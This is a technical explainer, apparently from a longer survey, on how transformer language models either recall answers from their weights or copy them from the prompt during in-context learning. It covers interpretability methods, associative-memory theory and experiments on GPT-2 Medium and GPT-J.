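# Recall from Pretraining and Copying from the Prompt in In-Context Learning

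## Two kinds of in-context task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training, and they store what the model has retained from its training text. An answer can come from the weights (pretraining memory, also called parametric knowledge) or from the current prompt (local context).

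Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compare the two kinds of task in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* using a pair of prompts. The first asks for the capital of Somalia, gives the answer Mogadishu, then asks for the capital of Poland and stops before the answer. The second ends the same way but begins by stating that the capital of Somalia is Mogadishu and the capital of Poland is Warsaw. A competent model completes both with "Warsaw", which can only come from its weights in the first case but which it could copy from the prompt in the second. Since the output is the same, we have to look inside the model to find out whether it recalled the word or copied it.

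### Abstractive and extractive tasks

Merullo and colleagues call a task extractive when the exact tokens of the answer (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes) appear in the prompt, and abstractive when the answer does not appear there and the model has to produce it from its weights. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides a collection of more than 40 small tasks in the same way.

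| Class | Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | Capital of a country | Poland | Warsaw |
| Abstractive | Antonym | good | bad |
| Abstractive | English to Spanish | answer | respuesta |
| Abstractive | Past tense | abolish | abolished |
| Abstractive | Capitalisation | brown | Brown |
| Extractive | First item of a list | pen, cloud, window | pen |
| Extractive | The fruit among animals | horse, apple, wolf | apple |

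Of the abstractive rows, only the capital city is a fact about the world. Capitalisation is abstractive even though "brown" is in the prompt, because a model's vocabulary holds "brown" and "Brown" as separate entries and the model learned the link between them in training. Merullo and colleagues used this to build two nearly identical tests. Each prompt lists some coloured objects and asks for the colour of one, here brown, after a worked example. When the example answers "silver", as written in its list, the pattern calls for "brown", which is in the prompt. Capitalising the first letter of the example's answer makes the task abstractive, because the pattern then calls for "Brown", which the prompt does not contain.

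The distinction is less clear when a task has only a few possible answers. Todd and colleagues count classifying the sentiment of film reviews as abstractive, yet a prompt with ten labelled reviews will almost certainly contain both "positive" and "negative". Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran 34 abstractive tasks twice, once with ordinary examples and once with examples whose answers all differed from the answer to the question. An ordinarily trained model with one billion parameters averaged 20.6% correct with the ordinary examples and 15.1% with the restricted ones. On the three tasks that take whole sentences as input, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Much of the apparent abstractive ability on those three tasks depended on the correct label appearing in the prompt. Naming the capitals of Somalia and Poland does not have this problem, because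 no country's capital is the answer for another country.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token of the prompt a position and keeps a vector at that position, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in GPT-2 Medium, the small model that Merullo and colleagues examined most closely. Every layer adds its output to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, a view of the architecture that later work takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the last position of the prompt, where the prediction of the next token takes shape, layer $\ell$ performs this update:

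$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network (also called the FFN or MLP).

An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there after a linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues studied, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, or 448 in all. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so the word "Warsaw" near the top of a prompt can influence the last position only if attention heads carry information from it there.

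After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector, every head output and every feed-forward output. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) writes it out this way, which makes it possible to calculate how much each term adds to the logit of "Warsaw". However, the sum shows only each component's direct contribution. A head in layer 5 may matter mostly because its output feeds into a feed-forward layer in layer 15, and researchers have to intervene in the computation to see that indirect effect.

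### Logit lens, ablation and activation patching

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, observes a model without intervening in it. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer, applies the output matrix as if the model had already finished, and reads off the most likely token. Merullo and colleagues compare it to print statements in a program. In one of their cases, GPT-2 Medium gets the question about Poland with no example before it and begins its reply with "The", as if starting a full sentence. The lens shows "Poland" as the leading candidate through several late layers before "The" replaces it, so it reveals an intermediate state that can't be seen in the reply. But for the running pair of prompts, everything in the lower half of GPT-2 Medium decodes as nonsense, presumably because those layers work in a form that the output matrix doesn't translate. Later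 layers also may not use a token that the lens can read.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular component. Researchers delete the component's output, or replace it with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and count the answers that the model now gets wrong. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, rely mainly on averages because zeros can put a model into states unlike any it met in training, and those unfamiliar states may cause some of the errors. Researchers also need to check whether the ablation harms other tasks. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) includes this check for its method of finding heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Ablating those heads makes retrieval from the prompt much worse, while accuracy on tasks such as naming a city's country stays near its normal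 level. Even with this check, other heads may do the same job and hide the loss, and, as Yang and colleagues object, ablation measures how much a head matters without explaining what it does.

Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Todd and colleagues give it an exact form. They record the average output $\bar a$ of a head over prompts whose examples correctly show a task, say countries with their capitals. Then they run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ in which they have shuffled the answers, so that Somalia goes with Cairo and Egypt with Athens, and the examples no longer show any consistent relation. During that run they overwrite the head's output with $\bar a$ and see how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

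$$\text{effect} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. A large effect means that the head's output carries information that can restore the answer. Whether the model depends on that head in normal use is a matter for ablation. Todd and colleagues applied the measure to every head and summed the strongest few into what they call a function vector, an activation that can trigger the demonstrated task in another prompt.

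All three tools require access to a model's weights and activations, so nearly all of this research is on open models, many of them small by current standards.

### Three neighbouring distinctions

Researchers have also divided in-context learning into two kinds in several other ways, and a result about one of these divisions is easy to mistake for a result about abstractive and extractive tasks.

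Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition from task learning. In task recognition the examples only help the model identify a task that it already met in training. In task learning the model picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. To isolate recognition they gave the examples random labels, which destroys the pairing but still displays the kind of input and the range of labels. With eight such examples the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance, and larger models did little better. To isolate learning they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, and here size mattered a great deal: with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model called OPT matched their own scores with ordinary labels. (Pan and colleagues call the arbitrary labels "abstract", which has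 nothing to do with abstractive tasks.)

This division concerns how the model determines what to do, which is a separate question from where the answer comes from. Giving Poland's capital after the Somalia example takes both recognition and recall. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests recognition on nearly the same material, with Germany and Berlin as the example and Japan as the question, by checking whether "Berlin" brings up the token "capital" inside the model. Sorting reviews into "0" and "1" requires learning a new mapping, even though both possible answers are in the prompt. The heads that Yang and colleagues assign to recognition and to learning come mostly from classification tasks like this, where the correct label has usually appeared among the eight examples. Their results therefore do not separate recall from copying.

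The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come closer to the distinction between copying and recall. An open-book question follows a passage that contains an answer, as in the prompt with Warsaw, while a closed-book question has no such passage. But the terms belong to question answering and don't obviously apply to antonyms or capital letters, and the two settings may differ in more than the source of the answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used the terms to sort attention heads into those that contribute most with a passage present and those that contribute most without one. When they ablated the open-book heads, the model also lost a noticeable share of its closed-book answers. They attribute this to some of these heads processing the question itself, which a model has to do in either setting.

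The last of these divisions separates understanding a passage from retrieving a stored fact. Wang and colleagues use it, classifying 16 datasets, such as hate-speech and sentiment classification, as understanding and 17 from Todd and colleagues' collection as retrieval. Understanding in this sense differs from copying. A reader can tell that a review is hostile even if it never uses the word "negative", and a model can copy a name from a passage without understanding the rest. The categories also match poorly across papers. Wang and colleagues treat sentiment classification as using information in the prompt, while Todd and colleagues list it as abstractive, along with naming capitals.

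### What the comparison has to decide

"Extractive" describes a prompt and leaves open how the model answers it. If the prompt states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the model can copy the answer, but the fact is still in its weights, and Merullo and colleagues note that recalling it remains a valid way to answer. There is some evidence that models do rely on memory in such cases. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studies prompts that conflict with a memorised fact, and it identifies some heads that push the model towards the memorised answer and others that push it towards the answer in the prompt. Kahardipraja and colleagues ablated the heads they associate with stored knowledge and found that answers from false passages became slightly more frequent, as one would expect if those heads had been competing with the passage. When the passage is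 true, recall and copying both produce "Warsaw", so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which one the model used.

A model can't copy an answer that isn't in the prompt, but it can still copy other information from the prompt. To produce "Warsaw" at the last position, the model must bring information about "Poland" there, and only attention heads can move information between positions.

The two kinds of task could be related in at least three ways. The model may use different components for recall and copying. It may use the same components differently, for instance with a head attending to "Poland" during recall and to "Warsaw" during copying. Or the two tasks may share their early steps, with heads moving a word to the last position in both cases and a later step turning "Poland" into "Warsaw" only when the prompt lacks the answer.

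Merullo and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers support recall and attention supports copying. Their main evidence is that removing feed-forward layers harms abstractive tasks far more than extractive ones. Separate components would produce this one-sided loss, but so would a shared process with an extra step for recall. The loss could also arise partly because extractive prompts are easier, as Merullo and colleagues concede for the capitals, and an easier task may survive more damage of any kind. Evidence for fully separate components would also need to include the opposite loss, where removing some set of attention heads stops the model from copying "Warsaw" but not from recalling it.

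## Why recalling and copying call for different computations

The proposal that feed-forward layers support recall while attention supports copying is appealing partly because of the transformer's design. Only part of the proposal follows from the architecture without any experiment.

A transformer's output depends only on its prompt and its weights. Suppose we train one model on ordinary text and another on text that always gives Kraków as the capital of Poland, then ask both for Poland's capital after the Somalia example. They get the same prompt but give different answers, so the difference must come from the weights. Each model needs a stored mapping from Poland and the request for a capital to a particular city. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that if each of $N$ items has an answer drawn at random from $M$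 possibilities, a model must store at least $N \log_2 M$ bits to get them all right. For 200 countries and 200 candidate capitals, that comes to about 1,500 bits.

When the prompt states the capital, the model doesn't need to have it stored in its weights. But "Warsaw" is then at an earlier position, and only attention moves information between positions, so the model must use attention to copy the answer to the last position.

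### How attention carries a word

At the last position $T$, an attention head computes

$$\sum_{j \le T} A_j \, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{t \le T} \exp(q \cdot k_t)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The head derives a key $k_j$ from each $x_j$ and a query $q$ from $x_T$, and a closer match gives position $j$ a larger attention weight $A_j$. The head sums the value vectors $W_V x_j$, weighted by $A_j$, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the sum into an update to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are two separate computations, with the queries and keys determining which positions the head reads from and $W_O W_V$ determining the effect of what it reads.

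Take the prompt that states both capitals. Write $v_{\text{Warsaw}}$ for the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Warsaw", treat the directions for different cities as perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that $W_O W_V$ turns the vector at each city's position into that city's direction. If the head gives "Warsaw" an attention weight of 0.9 and "Mogadishu" 0.1 (which happens when their scores $q \cdot k_j$ differ by about 2.2), it adds

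$$0.9\, v_{\text{Warsaw}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{Mogadishu}}$$

and "Warsaw" gets the higher score. Now change "Warsaw" to "Lima" in the prompt. If the attention weights stay the same, the head adds $0.9\, v_{\text{Lima}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{Mogadishu}}$ and the copied answer is Lima, though nothing in the model has changed. The attention weights will stay roughly the same if the head finds the word through the text that precedes it. Induction heads work in this way, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as predicting from the context rather than from the training data.

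Copying also depends on weights, since the matrix $W_O W_V$ is learned in training, but those weights need to store very little. A matrix that passes every token through unchanged would work for Warsaw, Lima and any other token, and it would contain nothing about Poland. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in a small one-layer model by computing the eigenvalues of each head's full path from input token to output logit. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that tokens raise their own probability when the head attends to them. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying, though they caution that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

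### A memory made of weights

The simplest mathematical model of stored facts is a linear associative memory. It represents each country by a key vector $k_i$ and each capital by an output vector $v_i$, and adds up the products of the pairs in a single matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

With two countries, multiplying the matrix by the key for Poland gives

$$W k_{\text{Poland}} = v_{\text{Warsaw}}\,(k_{\text{Poland}} \cdot k_{\text{Poland}}) + v_{\text{Mogadishu}}\,(k_{\text{Somalia}} \cdot k_{\text{Poland}})$$

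If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so the matrix returns exactly $v_{\text{Warsaw}}$. No term comes from the prompt's text. Changing "Warsaw" to "Lima" in the prompt does not change $W$, so the key for Poland still retrieves Warsaw.

Suppose instead that the two keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.2. The matrix now returns $v_{\text{Warsaw}} + 0.2\, v_{\text{Mogadishu}}$. The second term is interference from the other fact, but the answer is still correct because Warsaw scores 1 and Mogadishu only 0.2. If the output vectors also overlap by 0.2, the scores become 1.04 and 0.4, and the margin shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64. With thousands of facts in the matrix, many such small errors add up.

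A memory without interference can store only $d$ facts, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal keys. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and their number is not limited to $d$. Each unwanted fact then adds an error of about $1/d$ to a city's score, with one factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the keys and another from the output vectors. The errors vary in sign, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays well below the correct score of 1 as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. Nichani and colleagues prove that this estimate is right up to logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the exact threshold for large $d$ as $p \log p = d^2/2$, where $p$ is the number of associations. For $d = 1000$, that is about 46,500 facts in a matrix of a million weights, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal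 keys.

Ordinary training could produce such a matrix in a real network. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the input and output vectors stay fixed, gradient descent on next-token prediction produces a weighted sum of these products. It also points out that a linear memory treats each part of its input separately. Given the sum of the vectors for "Poland" and "capital", the memory returns the sum of what it stores for each. It cannot attach a new output to the combination, but most facts concern a combination, because "Poland" alone doesn't specify whether to return the capital, currency or official language.

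### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer has the non-linear step that the linear memory lacks. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where the rows of the layer's first weight matrix supply the keys $k_i$, those of its second matrix supply the values $v_i$, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $f$ this would be the matrix $W$ again. With it, and with a constant to set a threshold, a single key can respond to a combination. Let the key be the sum of the vectors for "Poland" and "capital", again orthogonal and of length 1, and subtract 1 before applying ReLU. A question about Poland's capital gives $2 - 1 = 1$, so the layer adds the value for Warsaw. A question about Poland's currency gives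 $1 - 1 = 0$, and the layer adds nothing from this key.

The formula closely resembles the one for attention. Both compare a vector with a list of keys and add up the matching values, except that attention rescales its coefficients to sum to 1. An attention head computes its keys and values from each prompt, whereas a feed-forward layer keeps the ones it learned in training. Putting "Lima" in the prompt can change $x$, and therefore which memories activate, but it can't add Lima to the feed-forward layer's list or remove Warsaw from it.

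Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys and values of a trained model mean anything. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they were more likely to share a subject, such as television series.

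For the values, they used the output matrix to find the token that each value vector promotes most, and checked whether it matched the token that followed the passage that activated the corresponding key most strongly. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. Above that, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is small but thousands of times the 0.0004% they give for random guessing. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its memories. So one cannot expect to find a single key that holds Warsaw.

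These results support describing feed-forward layers as memories for patterns in text, which include more than facts about the world. One value, for example, promoted "part" after phrases such as "owing in large". The key-value form is not evidence that feed-forward layers are special, because the same description applies to other layers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, a theoretical paper from 2022, extends it to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, with the layer's training examples as the memories. Each attention head contains several linear layers.

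### Where the stored facts could be

Nichani and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer needs to recall facts. In their task, the prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", scattered among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the matching answer. They prove that the model can do this perfectly in two ways. In one, attention picks out the subject and the relation and passes their sum to the feed-forward layer, which stores the facts. The number of feed-forward parameters must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

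Their other construction has no feed-forward layer. The heads' value and output matrices store, for each subject, all the answers that belong to it, and for each relation, all the answers of that type. When the head outputs are added together, the correct answer is the only one that both sources support:

| Candidate | From "Poland" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
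| złoty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mogadishu | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Somali shilling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This avoids the limitation that Bietti and colleagues describe, since no single association has to represent the combination. However, "capital" has to bring up every capital at once, so the dimension of the vectors must grow with the number of answers a relation has. The feed-forward construction does not have this requirement.

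Nichani and colleagues also trained small models on 1,024 facts and found that they could trade feed-forward parameters for attention parameters and the models would still answer almost perfectly. But however large the feed-forward layer was, the model needed a minimum number of attention parameters, because attention has to pick out the subject and the relation from the other tokens. Attention is therefore necessary for recall as well as for copying.

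Elhage and colleagues found stored knowledge in attention when they read the weights of one-layer models without feed-forward layers. If "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. It does so even if "Knesset" appears nowhere in the prompt, so attention alone is performing recall. The weakness of these models is that they add up separate associations, so a head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay".

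Facts may also be stored in the vectors that represent their subjects. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which the vector for Poland already contains its capital, currency and language, and the feed-forward layer only selects the one needed to answer the question. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts and found solutions of this kind. They then froze the feed-forward layer and gave the subjects new vectors encoding an entirely different set of facts. The layer selected the right answers without further training, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts. The total number of parameters is about the same as before, but most of the storage is in the table of token vectors. Deleting the feed-forward layer from such a model would destroy its recall even though the facts are stored in the token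 vectors.

All of these models are small, and all except those of Elhage and colleagues were trained on artificial tasks. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far large language models store facts in the same ways. One reason to expect large models to store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers is that these layers have most of the capacity. Geva and colleagues note that they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds in controlled experiments that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Direct comparisons suggest that models differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early feed-forward layers sharply reduced recall in GPT and LLaMA models, whereas in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, blocking early attention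 layers also reduced it substantially. The paper concludes that the Qwen models store many of their associations in attention. This conclusion is less certain than the measurement, because blocking attention also prevents the model from moving the subject and the relation to where it needs them.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Copying requires attention, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that a model will copy. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so a stored answer and a copied one can both contribute to a single prediction. In the numerical example, the memory with orthogonal keys adds $v_{\text{Warsaw}}$ and the attention head adds $0.9\, v_{\text{Warsaw}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{Mogadishu}}$. Warsaw then scores 1.9, with 1 from the memory and 0.9 from the prompt. If the prompt contains "Lima" instead, Warsaw scores 1 and Lima 0.9, so the model gives the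 stored answer. Doubling the head's output would make it answer Lima. The architecture doesn't fix the relative sizes of the two contributions, which depend on training.

Bietti and colleagues observed more selective copying in a small two-layer transformer. They generated text in which most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, but a few trigger characters in each sequence had a successor chosen for that sequence alone. When the triggers changed from one sequence to the next, the model's induction head retrieved whatever had followed each repeated character before. The model often used the retrieved character when it was an unlikely successor according to the general frequencies. An unlikely successor is a sign that the character before it is a trigger, so copying in this model depended partly on frequencies stored in the weights.

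## How a stored fact is recalled

To recall "Warsaw", a model has to turn a representation of "Poland" into one of "Warsaw" within its layers. In 2023 two groups traced this conversion in GPT models and described it differently. Merullo and colleagues found that the country first appears at the last position of the prompt and that a feed-forward layer there converts it into the capital. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the model collects facts about a subject at the subject's own position, and that attention heads then pick out the requested one.

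### From "Poland" to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a prompt that gives Somalia's capital as an example and leaves Poland's blank. They applied the logit lens to the last position after each of the 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. At layer 14 the top token is still the fragment "St". "Poland" is the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" is the top token from layer 19 to the end.

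They divide this sequence into three stages and borrow the names from programming, where a function takes an argument and returns a value. During argument formation, the argument "Poland" becomes the top token. During function application, the top token switches abruptly from "Poland" to "Warsaw", the value of get_capital(Poland). During saturation, the last stage, the top token no longer changes. When the prompt also states Poland's capital, "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 16, and "Poland" never does.

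To test whether the stages hold beyond one prompt, the researchers plotted the reciprocal rank of the argument and the answer at each layer, averaged over many prompts. Reciprocal rank is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and so on. The argument's curve rises and then falls as the answer's curve climbs past it, so the two form an X. The X appears for capital cities, capitalisation and past tenses in most of the models tested, which range from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. The curves cross about two-thirds of the way through the layers, regardless of model size. The plots include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when recall fails.

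The X is sharper in models with more layers. Merullo and colleagues suspect this is partly because they read the stream only once per layer, after the feed-forward update. In a shallow model, the argument could rise and disappear between two readings.

### One vector for every capital

At layer 19, the residual stream still decodes as "Poland" after the attention heads add their outputs, but it decodes as "Warsaw" after the feed-forward layer adds its output, $o_{19}$.

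Merullo and colleagues found that the layer's output for Poland, $o_{19}$, also works for China. Adding it where the stream holds "China" promotes "Beijing", so they call it $o_{\text{city}}$.

They compare this with Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the Word2Vec vector for "Poland" from the one for "Warsaw" and adding the one for "China" gives a vector close to the one for "Beijing". This works if the difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector is roughly the same for every country.

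Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, describe a geometry that has this property. In a simplified version, let $a$ be a direction that stands for "capital city" and let each country have its own direction $b$, with all directions perpendicular and of length 1. A country's vector is $0.1a + b$ and its capital's vector is $a + b$. The two share $b$, and the capital has much more of $a$. If we scale the vectors for the output words to equal length, their scores before and after adding $a$ to the vector for Poland are:

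| Residual stream | Poland | Warsaw | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1a + b$ | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| $1.1a + b$ | 1.10 | 1.48 | 0.78 |

Adding $a$ changes the top token from "Poland" to "Warsaw", as in the trace. If the stream starts with China's $b$ instead, adding the same $a$ makes "Beijing" the top token.

The vector $a$ contains nothing about Poland or Warsaw. They are connected through the $b$ that they share, which was in the stream before the addition. To the extent that $o_{\text{city}}$ works like $a$, feed-forward layer 19 supplies the relation "capital of", while the fact that Warsaw goes with Poland is stored in the vector for Poland and in the output matrix. This, like the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues, complicates the idea that feed-forward layers store facts.

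### Testing the vectors out of context

A prompt about capitals contains many cues that might make a model more likely to answer "Beijing". To remove them, Merullo and colleagues built prompts from repeated, unrelated words, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", and the prompt contains no cue for a capital. They replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with $o_{\text{city}}$, and did the same with vectors for capitalisation and the past tense. Each vector came from a single ordinary prompt.

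| Task | Target becomes the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalisation | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

For capitals, the target's average position improved from about 10th to 3rd. Regular and irregular past tenses improved to about 3rd from about 7th and 6th respectively, so the past-tense vector usually moves the right word up but rarely to the top. The similar gains for irregular verbs suggest that the vector does more than append "-ed". The vector for capitals came from a question about a country but also works on US states, where the right city rose from about 17th to 4th, though the intervention had no effect in about 20% of cases.

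The test is hard in one respect, because the vector has to overcome a repeating pattern that strongly favours "China". But 21.3% is still well below what a general capital-finding function would score. Merullo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to countries that were rare in the training data, whose capitals the model may not have learned well. In these cases the top prediction is usually still the country itself, but sometimes it is the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Other errors occur when the tokenizer splits a word. It keeps "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so the vector has to change the prediction from a whole word to "Pur", a fragment that many other words share.

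Replacing one layer's output raises the target's rank without bringing it to the top. The improvement is roughly the same for any single layer from 18 onwards. This suggests that the late feed-forward layers add similar vectors one after another, and that the switch at layer 19 in the running example happens when the accumulated change becomes large enough to alter the ranking.

Two further interventions show that the vectors can help the model answer ordinary prompts. For the coloured objects, Merullo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers in the top third of GPT-2 Medium with the capitalisation vector. The model then gave the correct capitalised colour in 29.5% of cases, compared with 41% for the intact model and 4.5% when those layers were simply removed. One fixed vector can therefore do much of what eight layers do for this task. Subtracting the vector turns capital letters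 into lower case. In the other intervention, they asked for capital cities without giving an example. The model answered in the expected one-word form only 5.6% of the time, but this rose to 33.0% when $o_{\text{city}}$ replaced layers 19 to 23.

### Relations that don't fit the arithmetic

The arithmetic needs a relation in which each argument has its own answer. Argentina and Mexico start from different vectors, so adding the same vector takes them to different places, but a question about official languages requires both to arrive at "Spanish". Word2Vec has trouble with relations of this kind, and Merullo and colleagues looked for the same weakness in GPT-2 Medium by adding six tasks:

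| Task | Relation | Accuracy with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% |
| Country to language | Many-to-many | 71.2% |
| Animal to category | Many-to-many | 30.4% |
| Noun to plural | One-to-one | 51.6% |
| Verb to third person | One-to-one | 22.4% |
| "Able" to "unable" | One-to-one | 12.0% |

In the first three tasks, the argument hardly rises in the middle layers. Adjectives and verbs show the X pattern, but plurals only sometimes do. The model answers best on nationality and language, where argument formation is absent, so it must have another way to recall facts, which works better on these tasks than the arithmetic does on verbs or adjectives.

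When Merullo and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-J, it worked well for capitalisation but only weakly improved results for capital cities and past tenses. They had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so a poor choice of layer may explain the difference. GPT-J may also rely less on a general "capital of" vector.

### Why training might produce the arithmetic

Bu and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that gradient descent can train a transformer to do this kind of arithmetic. They assume that every answer is one token, and that the directions for different tasks are perpendicular to each other and to the directions for particular words. Each task has one pair of opposite word directions, $b$ and $-b$, so it has two possible answers. A word can also belong to other tasks (China goes with Beijing as its capital and with the panda as its national symbol), but these extra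 meanings and the random noise must stay small.

The transformer has one layer. If $x_L$ is the final word of the prompt, such as "Poland", and $A_j$ are the attention weights, the output is

$$h = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} + x_L, \qquad u = \sum_{j<L} A_j W_V x_j$$

The sum covers only the words before $x_L$, and $x_L$ itself reaches the output through the residual connection. To turn $0.1a + b$ into something close to $a + b$, the first term has to supply $a$ and as little else as possible.

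Whether the model learns to do this depends on the training text. Bu and colleagues compare training on question-and-answer sentences, in which a word such as "capital" names the task, with training on lists of example pairs like the prompts used for testing. A model trained on single questions learns to extract $a$, and its error on prompts made of example pairs can become arbitrarily small with enough training and enough examples in the prompt. A model trained on lists of pairs learns a mixture of $a$ and other word directions, because words in the examples happen to share directions with the answer. These other directions interfere with the final word and keep the error above a fixed level. Using whole questions in the lists doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation with two tasks, the model trained on pairs was still wrong about 20% of the time after 5,000 passes through the data, while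 the one trained on single questions reached zero error within 2,000.

Oddly, the model trained on the test format does worse than the one trained on single questions. Single questions don't contain the distracting word directions before the final word, so the value matrix $W_V$ can't memorise them. A model that has learned only the task direction can also handle words that were absent from training, because the residual connection carries any new $b$.

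The theory assumes that countries and capitals already have vectors that differ by $a$. It shows that a model can learn to use this geometry through training, but doesn't explain how the geometry arises. Bu and colleagues support the assumption with plots of GPT-2 Medium's vectors at layer 22, where adding the task vector to a country's vector gives approximately its capital's vector, but they acknowledge that the real $o_{\text{city}}$ is not identical to the model's representation of "capital". Their transformer also has no separate feed-forward layer, and they use "MLP" to mean the value matrix inside attention, so the proof can't establish which component supplies $a$ in a real model.

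### Collecting facts at the subject's position

All the measurements so far concern the last position, but a model also processes "Poland" at the word's own position. An earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), drew attention to that position with a method called causal tracing. The method adds noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. It then restores one internal activation at a time and measures how much of that probability returns. The largest effects pointed to feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. The study also changed facts by editing the weights of feed-forward layers. Edits at the same token and in the middle layers worked best, carrying over to related prompts with the least damage to other facts.

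Changing a fact by editing certain weights is only limited evidence that those weights store it. Geva and colleagues point out that later work found a fact can also change after edits to weights far from where tracing locates it. They studied how information moves during recall rather than where facts are stored, using about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J. A typical query is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple", and they kept only queries that the model answered correctly.

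The researchers first blocked attention from the last position to the subject, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

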